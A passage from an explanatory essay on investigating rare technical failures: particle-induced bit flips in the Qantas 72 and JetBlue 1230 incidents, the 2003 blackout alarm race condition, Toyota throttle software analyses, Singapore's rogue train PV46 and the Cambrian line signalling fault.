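High-energy particles from space constantly strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of secondary particles, including neutrons. A neutron that hits a memory chip can leave enough charge to change a stored bit. This change, called a single-event upset, is the most common single-event effect (an effect of one particle on electronics). Most changed bits do no harm, but one in the data that controls a program can put the program in a state its designers did not foresee. Restarting the computer will erase all trace of the change.

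The affected units were certainly vulnerable because they lacked error correction, which stores extra bits so that a computer can detect and repair a changed one. Northrop Grumman added it to units built from late 2002, a few months after these two were built. Tests in 1993 suggested that the type of memory in these units would have an upset about every 75 days if operated continuously at 45,000 feet in a polar region.

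However, nobody had reproduced the spikes with particle radiation. In 2005, during an inquiry into a different failure, engineers had put a unit with the same type of processor board into a neutron beam. Its software became corrupted after about a minute, but the unit sent out no spikes. The test was a single run on a different unit, with neutrons near the low end of the relevant energy range.

An expert told the ATSB that the best test would be to expose the affected units to a neutron beam with a wide range of energies. Northrop Grumman and Airbus did not think it worthwhile, because suitable facilities were hard to arrange and a more common failure, such as a frozen processor, might keep stopping the test before the rare one appeared. A test that produced no spikes would therefore have proved little. But if the beam had produced them, it would have demonstrated a mechanism, which the investigators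 lacked for every trigger on the list.

The strongest argument against a particle strike is that unit 4167 failed twice, since two particles would be very unlikely to hit the same transistor in one unit. But there may have been several places where a hit would have the same effect, and chips with the same part number can differ up to tenfold in sensitivity if they come from different batches. Radiation was normal on all three flights, which neither supports a particle strike nor rules one out, because some particles are always present at cruising altitude.

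### The ATSB's standard of proof

The ATSB lists "contributing safety factors", whereas the NTSB states a probable cause. A factor qualifies if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. Under the last condition, investigators can include causes further back in the chain, such as the suspected weakness in unit 4167.

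"Probably" here means with a probability of more than 66%, the level a factor must exceed to count as contributory, according to Kym Bills, then head of the ATSB (Bills (2007)). Australia's aviation regulator objected to this standard after the ATSB applied it to a 2005 crash that killed 15 people at Lockhart River, Queensland. The head of a government review and a state coroner each found most of the criticism unwarranted, according to AeroSafety World (2008). *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (Walker and Bills (2008)) sets out the reasoning behind the method.

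For Qantas 72, the gap in the filter easily met the standard, because it was present in the software and simulations showed that it could produce the recorded elevator movements. A single-event upset did not meet the standard, because the ATSB could not show that one had occurred. It listed the unit's vulnerability to particles under "other safety factors", a category for hazards worth reporting that it could not tie to the accident.

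The ATSB was right not to name a particle as the trigger by elimination alone. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where "likely" also starts at 66%, "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. If the ATSB used these words the same way, the six "very unlikely" triggers and the one "unlikely" trigger could have a combined probability of up to 93%. The true total is probably far lower, since several of the triggers had more than one kind of evidence against them. But elimination would make a particle the probable trigger only if the total were well below 93% and the list of possible triggers were complete.

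### Correcting the filter without the trigger

Airbus could prevent another pitch-down without knowing what triggered the data unit's failure. The failure was rare and nobody could reproduce it, but the filter responded to a given pattern of spikes the same way every time, so engineers could test a correction in simulation as often as they liked. A filter that rejects repeated spikes also works whether they come from a particle, a weak chip or an unknown cause.

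As a first measure, Airbus told crews on 15 October 2008, eight days after the accident, to switch off a data unit that showed the relevant fault warning. When unit 4122 failed that December, the crew switched off its air data after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. But the unit kept sending inertial data, so Airbus revised the procedure in January 2009.

The whole Qantas A330 fleet had an interim version of new software by November 2009. The new software still averages readings 1 and 2 but no longer holds the old value for 1.2 seconds. It also checks each reading for oscillation and ignores an erratic unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

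Correcting the data unit was harder. Northrop Grumman tried having the unit compare the labels and data it sent with those it should have sent, but this slowed other urgent tasks. The company then changed the unit's self-tests in another way. The ATSB expected this change to make the unit more likely to stop sending data and report a fault if the problem recurred.

The low failure rate would not have forced Airbus to act. One pitch-down in 28 million flight hours is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the 10⁻⁷ that certification guidance allowed for an event of this severity. But a single event gives only a rough estimate, and the 95% upper bound of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ is over the limit.

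### JetBlue 1230

In 2025, Airbus again had to decide whether to act on an unexplained pitch-down. On 30 October, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped. The autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA).

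The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026. Such reports set out early facts and do not give a probable cause. JetBlue 1230 lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The other 102 people on board were unhurt (Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces the NTSB's text).

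Suspicion fell on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs). An A320 has two, which control pitch and roll and prevent extreme manoeuvres. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) explains that if one fails, the system reassigns its work. The BEA's notice states that the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover".

On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on. The same day, European and US regulators issued emergency directives requiring airlines to replace or modify ELACs with a recent software version, L104, before flying passengers again. For most aircraft, that meant going back to the previous version. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and within days fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

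### Was the Sun to blame?

Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation on 30 October had been unremarkable and far below the level that would affect aircraft electronics. He suspected a galactic cosmic ray instead.

Galactic cosmic rays arrive constantly from outside the solar system, many of them probably from exploded stars. Solar storms add occasional bursts, but Earth's magnetic field keeps most solar particles away from latitudes as low as the Gulf. In the ATSB's figures for Qantas 72, the flux without a storm at 40,000 feet and 45 degrees latitude is about 5,600 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour, roughly 300 times that at ground level. A quiet Sun is therefore very little evidence against a single-event upset, even though it is good evidence against a solar storm.

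The source of the particle also affects how airlines should manage the risk. If only a solar storm could cause the failure, airlines could ground vulnerable aircraft when forecasters expected one. But if ordinary cosmic rays are enough, every flight is exposed, so the protection has to be built into the computer.

A computer switchover and a particle strike are compatible explanations, because a corrupted ELAC could have caused the switchover, but an ordinary electrical fault could also have caused it. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports an unproven claim by three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the avionics company Thales that the airline already knew of a "reoccurring autopilot glitch" involving the ELACs. Evidence of earlier pitch changes on the same aircraft would point towards a weak part or bad connection, as the repeat failure did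 for unit 4167.

### Two decisions to act early

In both cases Airbus acted before anyone had established the trigger, but its reasons for expecting the fix to work differed. After Qantas 72, its engineers could show how the false readings had moved the elevators and test whether a new filter would stop such readings from doing so. The published evidence on JetBlue 1230 includes no comparable demonstration. Going back to older software protects aircraft only if the newer version made them vulnerable. Software can affect whether the computer detects a corrupted value before acting on it, though not how often particles hit a chip. The older software may not help if the cause was a failing part or a flaw in switchovers that both versions share.

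The decision was still sensible. The older version already had a record in service and most airlines could install it quickly, so the downside of being wrong was modest compared with the risk of a stronger pitch-down. In 2008 Airbus had no earlier filter to return to, because the gap had existed since the aircraft entered service, so it had to rely on pilots switching off the data unit until the new software was ready.

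A long period without another upset will not show whether the 2025 measure was the right one. A single upset led to the directives, so years could pass before another even if the change made no difference. For Qantas 72, engineers can feed the corrected filter the same two spikes and check that the elevators stay still. An equivalent test for JetBlue 1230 would require finding a particular corruption that makes the L104 software lower the nose, then showing that the older version handles it safely.

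## Searching the software: the 2003 blackout and Toyota's throttle

A software fault remains in the code after an accident, and two large inquiries relied on searching the code for one. After the 2003 North American blackout, engineers found a fault in an Ohio utility's alarm software and reproduced it. After thousands of complaints about Toyotas speeding up by themselves, NASA engineers found nothing in the code to explain them, but an expert witness who had more of the code and more time to study it disagreed.

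### A control room without alarms

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected. Operators at FirstEnergy, the utility that owned the lines, could have acted to keep the failure from spreading, but they did not know the lines were out. The blackout that followed cut off power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada.

Grid operators rely on an energy management system, a set of computers that collects readings from the network and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. FirstEnergy used the XA/21, made by General Electric (GE). BTW Media, using times from the official chronology, reports that the XA/21's alarm program stopped working at about 14:14 and that the first of the three lines failed at 15:05:41.

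The program gave no sign that it had stopped, so the operators took the lack of new alarms to mean the grid was quiet, and they discounted phone calls warning that conditions were getting worse. Meanwhile unprocessed events piled up, and within half an hour the server running the program failed. A backup server took over and also failed. Hours passed before anyone understood the problem and restarted the systems.

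A worm called Blaster had begun spreading three days earlier, and many people suspected it. The XA/21 did not run on Windows, so Blaster could not have infected it, but GE did not immediately rule out an indirect effect.

### How two processes can corrupt one number

The cause was a race condition. Two processes in the alarm software used the same data structure, and a coding error in one of them let both write to it at once. This corrupted the data, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

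A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program stores the number of alarms waiting for attention, and the number is 5. Process A adds new alarms to the list and raises the count by one each time. Process B removes alarms and lowers the count by one. Each process has to read the count, calculate the new value and write it back. If one finishes before the other starts, one arrival and one removal leave the count at 5. If they overlap, this can happen:

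| Step | Process A (adds an alarm) | Process B (removes an alarm) | Stored count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 5 | | 5 |
| 2 | | Reads 5 | 5 |
| 3 | | Writes 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Writes 6 | | 6 |

If five alarms are waiting but the count is six, a program that must bring the count to zero before it updates the operators' screen will handle the five alarms and then search forever for a sixth. A check for crashes will find nothing wrong, because the program is still running.

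Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes one process wait until the other has finished. A lock works only if every process that uses the data acquires it first.

### Widening the window

About half a dozen GE employees worked on the problem with FirstEnergy and the consultants KEMA. They spent weeks reading system data and the alarm program's roughly one million lines of code. According to Kevin Poulsen's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (The Register, 2004), they eventually reproduced the stall in a Florida laboratory by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms. They identified the fault about eight weeks after the blackout.

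Adding a delay makes the fault in the example above easier to reproduce. Process B does harm if it writes between A's read and A's write. If that gap lasts two milliseconds and B writes once every ten seconds, at moments unrelated to A, the chance of a collision is 1 in 5,000 each time A runs. A two-second pause between A's read and write raises the chance to 1 in 5. GE's fault also had a window of milliseconds, and it needed an unusual combination of alarms.

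Print statements can hide a race condition, but GE's engineers used the same sensitivity to timing to bring one out.

Altering a system to make it fail can produce a failure that would never occur in service, as with the 737 rudder valve that jammed only at temperatures no flight would reach. Adding delays is less artificial, because a computer that runs several processes can pause one at almost any point to run another. An order of steps that occurs with an added delay can therefore usually occur without it, only less often. The method would mislead if the added delay were longer than any real pause, or if some other part of the software kept the two steps apart. The program that stalled in GE's experiment had also stalled in Ohio, which makes the race condition a very strong explanation, although the experiment did not show directly what happened there.

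Mike Unum, a manager at GE, told The Register that the XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without anyone seeing the fault. He doubted that more testing would have found it. By the rule of three, three million hours without a failure give an upper bound of about one failure per million hours, or one every 114 years for a single system. But GE had more than 100 customers. If each ran one system, they ran nearly 900,000 hours a year in total, so the record was compatible with a failure among them almost every year.

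Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected to GE's defence, arguing that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on designing reliable software. Unum was probably right about testing, but Neumann's argument about prevention is stronger, because a lock that no process can bypass prevents collisions no matter how rare they are.

GE sent a correction to every XA/21 customer, with a tool to repair alarm logs that the fault had corrupted. FirstEnergy installed it but brought forward plans to replace the XA/21 with another supplier's system, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*.

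Investigators blamed the blackout more on organizational failures than on the race condition. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), which investigated for both governments, concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. It counted the silent alarm failure among the direct causes, but put most of the blame on FirstEnergy for poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. The industry's reliability council, NERC, went further in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause because people and organizations had made the decisions that left the grid exposed. The alarms had been out for 51 minutes when the first line failed. A simple independent check on the alarm program could have given the operators most of that time to arrange another way of monitoring the grid.

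### Thousands of complaints and no car that would repeat the fault

From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls how much air enters the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, a computer calculated how far to open the throttle, and a motor moved it. Some owners complained that their cars had accelerated on their own, often adding that the brakes seemed not to work. In 2010 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible.

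According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), NHTSA received 9,698 complaints of unintended acceleration between 2000 and 2010, including 3,054 about Toyotas. Drivers typically reported such an event about once in 1.4 billion miles. It lasted from seconds to minutes, stored no fault code, left no physical evidence and did not happen again. NASA never found a Toyota that would repeatedly open its throttle wide on its own. The crash recorder in the 2005 Camry recorded no data from before an impact, so it could not show which pedal a driver had pressed.

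Toyota had reported testing the whole system for 35 million miles. At one event per 1.4 billion miles, those miles would have had about a 2.5% chance of including an event.

Complaints rose when the subject was in the news, but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced electronic throttles. This makes it unlikely that the electronics caused most of the events, but it is much weaker evidence against a fault that might cause only a handful among thousands.

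With no failing car to examine, NASA used fault trees and similar diagrams to look for anything that could open the throttle wide without storing a fault code. The team was left with two possibilities. Two faults in the pedal sensors might together imitate a driver pressing the pedal, or the main processor's software might malfunction in a way the monitoring system missed.

### Tin whiskers and radio interference

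The pedal had two sensors so that the computer could compare their signals. In a pedal from a car whose owner had complained, NASA found a partial short circuit between the two. When engineers took the pedal apart, they saw that a tin whisker, a thin metal crystal that can grow from tin plating, had caused it. A second whisker of similar length had not caused a short.

With the first short in place, a second fault of a particular kind could in theory have caused unintended acceleration. But both faults needed an electrical resistance within a narrow range and had to arise in the right circuit at the right time. The computer would also normally have stored a code for the first fault, and Toyota's warranty records did not show the expected pattern of codes. NASA measured the circuits in six cars that had drawn complaints and found no sign of the necessary shorts.

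NASA also exposed the six cars to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per metre, compared with the 30 or so at which manufacturers typically certify cars. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up. Engineers did get a throttle to open by separating the two pedal wires from the rest of the cable and injecting a strong signal directly into them, but NASA judged that nothing in normal use would do this.

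### What static analysis and model checking can prove

The Camry's engine software had more than 280,000 lines of code. NASA's software team studied it from April to August 2010, in offices that Toyota controlled. They began with static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it.

NASA's software appendix lists 418 warnings from a tool called Coverity. Another tool, CodeSonar, gave 962 warnings for possible buffer overruns alone, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The engineers reviewed the warnings and found none that led to unintended acceleration. The two tools' warnings hardly overlapped, which is a good reason to use both and not to put much trust in a clean result from either. Coverity also filters its warnings to keep the list short, so a lack of warnings from it is weak evidence that the code has no defects.

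Some static tools do provide proofs. One that NASA used, aiT, calculates the longest time a piece of code could take. In every case it could analyze, that was less than 10% of the time available. But this result depends on an accurate model of the processor, and Toyota's processor was proprietary, so NASA had to use the nearest match. The tool also could not account for interrupts or for several tasks sharing the processor, the conditions in which an overload would be most likely.

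Race conditions were a concern because the software had more than 9,000 variables that any task could access. NASA estimated that checking all of them by hand would take 17 to 34 weeks. Toyota said its engineers had done this check. NASA checked a small random sample and found no discrepancies.

Model checking is better suited to races. The engineer writes a model of the program and a claim about it, and the tool tries every possible order of steps to see whether any makes the claim false. In the alarm-count example, two processes with two steps each can run in six different orders, and four of them give the wrong count. A model checker would find these immediately, however rarely they occur in practice. But the number of orders grows rapidly with the number of steps, and two processes with ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders.

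Toyota's tasks block interruptions while they use shared data. NASA used a model checker called Spin to check whether this method prevents two tasks from ever being in the protected section at once, and Spin verified that it does in a fraction of a second. NASA noted that this rules out races only where the programmers had used the protection, and they had not used it everywhere.

The team built six such models. Spin verified three claims and found potential problems in two others, but the problems required unrealistic delays, and NASA could not connect them to unintended acceleration. The sixth model, of how the software learns the pedal's released position, was inconclusive. That process involves about 35 inputs from the rest of the car. Testing it properly required a simulation of the car to supply those inputs, but Toyota had none and there was no time to build one.

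For the same reason, NASA could not check the claim that mattered most, that the throttle never opens fully unless the driver presses the pedal all the way down. A proof about one part does not show that the parts work safely together. A proof also holds only if the model matches the code and includes whatever might go wrong. If the model assumes that memory keeps what the program writes there, it cannot show what happens when a particle flips a bit in memory. Both methods also need rules that somebody wrote, and a trained network has no such rules.

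NASA planned to run the complete program with simulated hardware faults, which would have been closer to GE's approach. The work began in mid-July, about a month before the software study ended, and produced only intermediate results.

### What NASA concluded

NASA found no proof that the electronics had caused the large throttle openings in the complaints, and it did not consider them a likely cause. It found one fault that, combined with an action by the driver, could make the throttle jump to 15 degrees. Other single faults could open it by less than 5 degrees. In all these cases the driver could release the accelerator or overcome the engine with the brakes.

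NASA also warned that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex electronics and software were free of errors.

Ray LaHood, the US transportation secretary, left out this caution when he said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas," as Automotive Fleet reported. The U.S. Department of Transportation was more careful in its announcement, saying that the two agencies had "identified no electronic cause", and no mechanical causes beyond the sticking and trapped pedals already known. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outside experts to work out how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

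### The dead task in Bookout v. Toyota

Jean Bookout and the family of the late Barbara Schwarz sued Toyota over a 2005 Camry, and the case came to trial in Oklahoma in October 2013 (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Morning Trial Proceedings*, 2013). Michael Barr, a software engineer, testified for them. His team had had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months. They had also read the software for the separate chip that monitored the main processor. NASA had not received that software.

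Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the case, disputed three of the protections that NASA had believed were in place:

| Protection | What NASA understood | What Barr reported |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate copies of critical variables | The software kept them | None for the throttle command or key operating-system data |
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Present | Absent |
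| Spare room in the stack | At most 41% in use | Up to 94% in use, before counting recursion |

The stack is an area of memory for temporary values, and if it overflows, the program can overwrite other data. Recursion, in which a function calls itself, uses more of the stack with each call. NASA had noticed the recursion and worried about it, but had relied on Toyota's figure for the rest of the stack use.

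Barr argued that corrupted memory could stop part of the software while the rest kept running. The Camry's program had 24 tasks, and the operating system kept a record of which to run. One changed bit in that record could stop a task, which he called task death. He was most concerned about a task he called Task X, which read the accelerator pedal and calculated the throttle command. If Task X died, another task would keep holding the throttle at the last command. The five fail-safe modes would not help, because they were also part of Task X.

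A watchdog timer should restart the computer when software stops responding, but Toyota's could not detect the death of most tasks. In vehicle tests, the deaths of 15 of the 24 tasks went undetected at least once. In one test of task death, a Camry with its cruise control set at 68 mph accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The monitor chip could respond to a change in braking, but if the driver was already touching the brake when Task X died, the chip acted only after the driver fully released it, which few people would do in a runaway car.

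This is strong evidence that the fail-safes had gaps. But the tests show only what happens after a task dies, much as Boeing's jamming tool showed only what happens after a rudder valve jams. Barr listed several kinds of defect in the code that could corrupt memory, including race conditions, but his slides describe no test in which one of them killed Task X during ordinary driving.

He explained the crash itself by ruling out other causes. With the throttle closed, the car should have stopped in a shorter distance. According to testimony, the driver was alert and braking. Photographs showed no floor mat trapping the pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. He concluded that Task X had "more likely than not" died undetected, but accepted that he could not be certain of the specific defect because restarting the car erased the evidence.

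This argument is weakest in ruling out driver error. A long stopping distance suggests an open throttle, but a driver can also open the throttle by pressing the accelerator by mistake. The case against that explanation depended on testimony, because no instrument had recorded the pedals.

### Toyota's answer and the verdict

Barr's slides also summarize Toyota's side, though only as its opponent saw it. Ishii, a Toyota witness, said in a deposition that all software has bugs and that what matters is whether a bug is important. Toyota's expert said the throttle system had "layers of protection" and described the monitor chip's brake check as a deliberate fail-safe. Barr replied that the layers had gaps running through them, and that a real fail-safe would work without the driver having to do something first.

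The jury found against Toyota, which then settled, according to a headline on the PriusChat owners' forum, *After losing verdict, Toyota settles in sudden acceleration case*.

A civil jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. Even if the jurors believed everything Barr told them, they would not have learned which defect corrupted the Camry's memory, because he did not claim to know. The verdict also does not show that software caused any other Toyota crash. Each crash would need its own evidence about the braking, the floor mats and the condition of the car.

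The verdict does not refute NASA's study either. Barr's findings undermine the parts that relied on error correction, duplicate variables and a half-empty stack. They do not change the complaint figures, which are the best evidence that electronics did not cause most of the events. Even if the software could cause a fatal crash, it may have caused very few. Barr is more convincing on how the fail-safes worked, but NASA's study is more convincing on how common such failures could be.

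### Why only one search ended in reproduction

GE's engineers knew from the start which program had failed and roughly when. They owned the code, so they could slow it down and run it as often as they liked. They also knew what they were trying to reproduce, because the alarm program had stayed stuck until someone restarted it.

The Toyota investigators first had to establish whether the software had failed. A car could accelerate because a software task had stopped running or because the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, and either could leave no record in the car's computer. Studying the code for longer might have revealed more defects, but it could not have shown what the driver did. A record of pedal positions and software errors would have helped far more. NASA found that the Camry could not save the state of its software before an event. The main processor could restart in about a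 tenth of a second while the car was moving, without the driver noticing or the recorder storing the restart.

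## Two railway faults: one found in fleet data, one lost with the logs

Toyota's investigators had thousands of complaints but almost no record of what had happened inside the cars. In Singapore in 2016, trains on the Circle Line kept braking for no apparent reason, and three data analysts started from a list of the incidents and found the cause overnight. In Wales a year later, a signalling computer stopped sending some speed limits to trains, and staff erased the best evidence of why while restoring the service.

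### Stops with no pattern

Trains on Singapore's Circle Line depend on a radio link to the signalling system and brake automatically if they lose it. On 29 August 2016, trains began losing the link repeatedly, causing delays for about five days. The Land Transport Authority (LTA) and the line's operator, SMRT, suspended mobile phone signals at four stations to see whether they were interfering with the link. According to Interference Technology's *Mystery Signal Disrupts Singapore Train*, two weeks later they still hadn't found the source of the problem and planned to install instruments to monitor the radio spectrum.

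The trouble returned in November. On the 5th, the authorities gave the data to Daniel Sim, Lee Shangqian and Clarence Ng of GovTech, the government's technology agency. *新加坡政府数据科学部门如何利用大数据协助诊断环线地铁故障*, a Chinese translation of Sim's blog post about the case, sets out the work step by step and includes the code.

SMRT's list gave the date, time, place, train number and direction for each of 259 emergency stops. The team first plotted one column at a time. Stops occurred all day, with more in the rush hours, when more trains were running. They occurred all round the line, with slightly more in the west. They involved 60 different trains, so no single train seemed to be at fault.

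### A trail running backwards

The team then combined the columns in a Marey chart, a railway graph with stations along one axis and time along the other. A moving train appears on it as a sloping line. The team had no train movements to draw, so they plotted each stop as a small triangle pointing in the train's direction of travel.

The whole chart still looked random, but when they zoomed in on 6 to 10 a.m., they saw that the stops came in sequences. Soon after one train braked, another train behind it, going the same way, braked too. Each sequence therefore moved along the route in the opposite direction to its trains.

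A train on the opposite track would produce this pattern. If it takes three minutes to travel between stations and oncoming trains run six minutes apart, it meets one every three minutes, each time one station further on. If it disrupts every train it meets, their stops will lie along its path, although the train causing them is not on the list.

To test this idea, the team wrote a rule for linking two stops. Both trains had to be going the same way, and the later stop had to be further back along their route. The time between the stops also had to be less than four minutes for each station separating them, because trains took two to four minutes from one station to the next. A program compared every pair of stops and joined the linked pairs into clusters, which contained 189 of the 259 stops, or 73%.

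That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule was loose enough to match many stops by chance. On the 28 stations between Dhoby Ghaut and HarbourFront, two stops at random places are about nine stations apart, and the rule allows them to be up to 36 minutes apart, which is one-thirtieth of an 18-hour day. If 21 stops by trains going one way were scattered at random over such a day, each would have a 1 − (29/30)^20, or about 49%, chance of matching at least one of the other 20.

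The team could have measured this effect by shuffling the times of the stops, rerunning the program many times and counting how often chance alone produced 73%. Sim's account describes no such test. The team guarded against a chance pattern mainly by checking the idea against information they had not used to form it.

### Catching train PV46

An ordinary trip from one end of the line to the other takes just over an hour. The analysts drew lines with that slope on the chart, and the clusters fitted them closely, which suggested that a single train was responsible. Random stops that met the loose rule would have been unlikely to follow the path of one train travelling back and forth at normal speed.

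The team needed to know which train had been there, but SMRT required more time to extract its detailed train logs. That night they went to the Kim Chuan depot and watched video of trains arriving at and leaving stations around the times of the stops. By 3 a.m. they suspected Passenger Vehicle 46 (PV46), which had entered service in 2015.

Later that Sunday, LTA and SMRT ran PV46 outside peak hours. No train had lost contact in this way that day before PV46 entered service, but once it was running, trains near it lost contact and braked. Because the team had named the train and predicted its effect in advance, this was much stronger evidence than a pattern found by searching old data.

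On Monday the analysts obtained records of PV46's past positions and concluded that PV46 could explain more than 95% of the stops between August and November. The rest might have been the occasional signal losses expected on any such line. Part of the increase from 73% came from correcting the first analysis, which had wrongly looked only for a train on the opposite track. GovTech's *Rogue Train along the Circle Line MRT* confirms that PV46 could disrupt any nearby train, including those behind it.

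The 95% figure would be stronger evidence if it were compared with the same figure for other trains. Every train on a busy line passes the others many times a day, so another train's position records might also have matched a fair number of the stops. But the Sunday test does not depend on this figure, and neither does the later evidence that the breakdowns stopped after the operator withdrew PV46, as reported in GovTech's *The Passion of Data-driven Policy*.

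### Why the affected trains hid the cause

SMRT's list had a row for each train that braked. PV46's fault did not disrupt its own link, so nothing in the list pointed to it. Counting stops by train is the usual way to find a bad unit in a fleet, but here it could only have singled out trains that were working properly.

Inspecting the trains that had stopped didn't help either. London Reconnections' *From Rail to Road* recounts that engineers found nothing wrong with them or with the signal transmitters. A maintenance shop would have correctly recorded each of these trains as "no fault found", because the fault was in another train. In the talk *Data Sleuthing and the Mystery of the Rogue Train* (Liu, 2017), GovTech director Liu Feng-Yuan put the choice as "Sickness or murder?", meaning a fault in the stopped trains or a cause outside them. The investigators had been looking for a fault that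 60 trains shared.

The method identified the train but didn't show what was wrong with it. In a statement quoted in Coconuts' *A train with faulty signalling hardware was the reason behind Circle Line's*, LTA reported a "strong likelihood" that intermittent hardware failure had made PV46 send erroneous signals. By January 2017 engineers had replaced the faulty component and returned the train to service under close supervision. Khaw wrote in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* that LTA and the manufacturer, Alstom, were still trying to find out why the component had failed and whether others from the same batch had the same problem.

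Sim acknowledged that the team was lucky to have so many stops close together. If the incidents had been more isolated, the zigzag on the chart would have been harder to see and the search would have needed more data and time. Investigators on the Cambrian Coast line had only one incident to work with.

### Green flags in Machynlleth

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals beside the track. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed. The driver sees these on a screen in the cab, and the train's equipment enforces them. In October 2017, the speed limits included seven temporary restrictions near level crossings, where people needed more time to see a train coming.

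On the morning of 20 October, four trains ran without these restrictions. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver was the first of the four to report that his screen was wrong. Nobody was hurt. The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) report *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) traced the problem to a computer restart the night before.

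The computer that restarted was the radio block centre, which sends the messages to trains. Its software was designed to restart whenever it found a conflict it could not resolve, and it did so 10 to 12 times a year. It kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but each restart erased the temporary restrictions, so a separate server had to send them again.

The same server ran the display that signallers used to check the result. A green flag meant the radio block centre held the right restriction, and a red one meant a mismatch. After a restart, signallers compared the flags with a printed list and then clicked a button to let trains run.

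The server's program had three threads, parts that run side by side. One exchanged messages with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block centre. The third, the Operation thread, passed restrictions in one direction between them and reports in the other, and compared the restrictions with the reports. The Operation thread stopped before or during the restart.

The two outer threads kept running. Each exchanged messages with its own computer every half second, and an alarm would have sounded if either link had failed, but no alarm monitored the middle thread. When the radio block centre restarted, it received no temporary restrictions and treated the line as having none. The terminal received updates only when something changed, so it kept the information from before the restart and showed every restriction as active. The button to release the trains also became available,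 although a mismatch should have disabled it.

The one visible difference was in how the flags came back after a restart. Normally, they disappeared and returned one at a time as the server checked each restriction. With the thread stopped, they all returned together, already green. The signallers' instructions did not require them to watch the flags return.

### What the repair erased

A signalling technician restarted the radio block centre at about 10:11, expecting the restrictions to reload. When they did not, he restarted the server and tried again. Just before noon he called a support engineer at the supplier, Ansaldo STS, which later became part of Hitachi STS. After further attempts, the engineer told him to delete the server's database of restrictions. Staff re-entered the restrictions, a test train confirmed that they were reaching the cab, and normal service resumed at 15:50.

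The deleted database would have shown whether its contents were corrupt, and the server's event log would have shown whether the Operation thread had stopped. The server kept the event log only if someone gave a command to save it. Nobody did, and new entries overwrote the old ones. Staff did save a log from a separate maintenance system. Neither Network Rail, which owns the line, nor Ansaldo had told them what to keep, so they decided based on how long each download took and what had been useful before, and neither the event log nor the database had ever been useful.

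Another trace, available only briefly, was the message "unknown exception", which a stopped Operation thread produces on a support terminal inside the server cabinet. The cabinet was in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and the signallers' training did not mention the message.

### Rebuilding the failure in France

Few records of the original design work remained, so Hitachi's engineers had to work out how the program functioned from the software itself. They built a copy of the Machynlleth system in a French laboratory and used diagnostic software to stop the Operation thread. Like the real system, the copy then sent no restrictions, and all the flags were green. Other failures they tried would have left an alert or log entry that was missing from the incident records.

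This showed what state the server had been in, but the engineers had stopped the thread by hand, so they next looked for something that could stop it in service. The database held each restriction as two entries with the same identity code, one giving its position in kilometres and the other its distance from a group of radio beacons on the track. When a standby server took over, its Operation thread matched the pairs. If a corrupted code left an entry unmatched, the thread stopped with the "unknown exception" message.

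The best evidence that this had happened in Wales came from the repair itself. There were two servers, each with its own database, and staff had restarted them in various combinations:

| Action on 20 October | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off server 1, cleared server 2's database and restarted server 2 | Server 2 received no restrictions from the radio block centre | The radio block centre held none |
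| Switched back to server 1 and restarted the radio block centre | Flags were green, but a test train received no restrictions | The failure was still present with server 1 |
| Let server 2 copy server 1's database, then restarted server 2 | "Unknown exception" | The copied data could stop a second server |
| Cleared server 1's database and restarted server 1 | Normal restart | The failure went away with the data |

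This resembles the replacement of the amplifier on the Coastal Inspiration, except that the suspect part was a set of data. The failure moved with the data to a second machine and stopped when staff deleted the data, so a hardware defect in server 1 is unlikely to be the cause.

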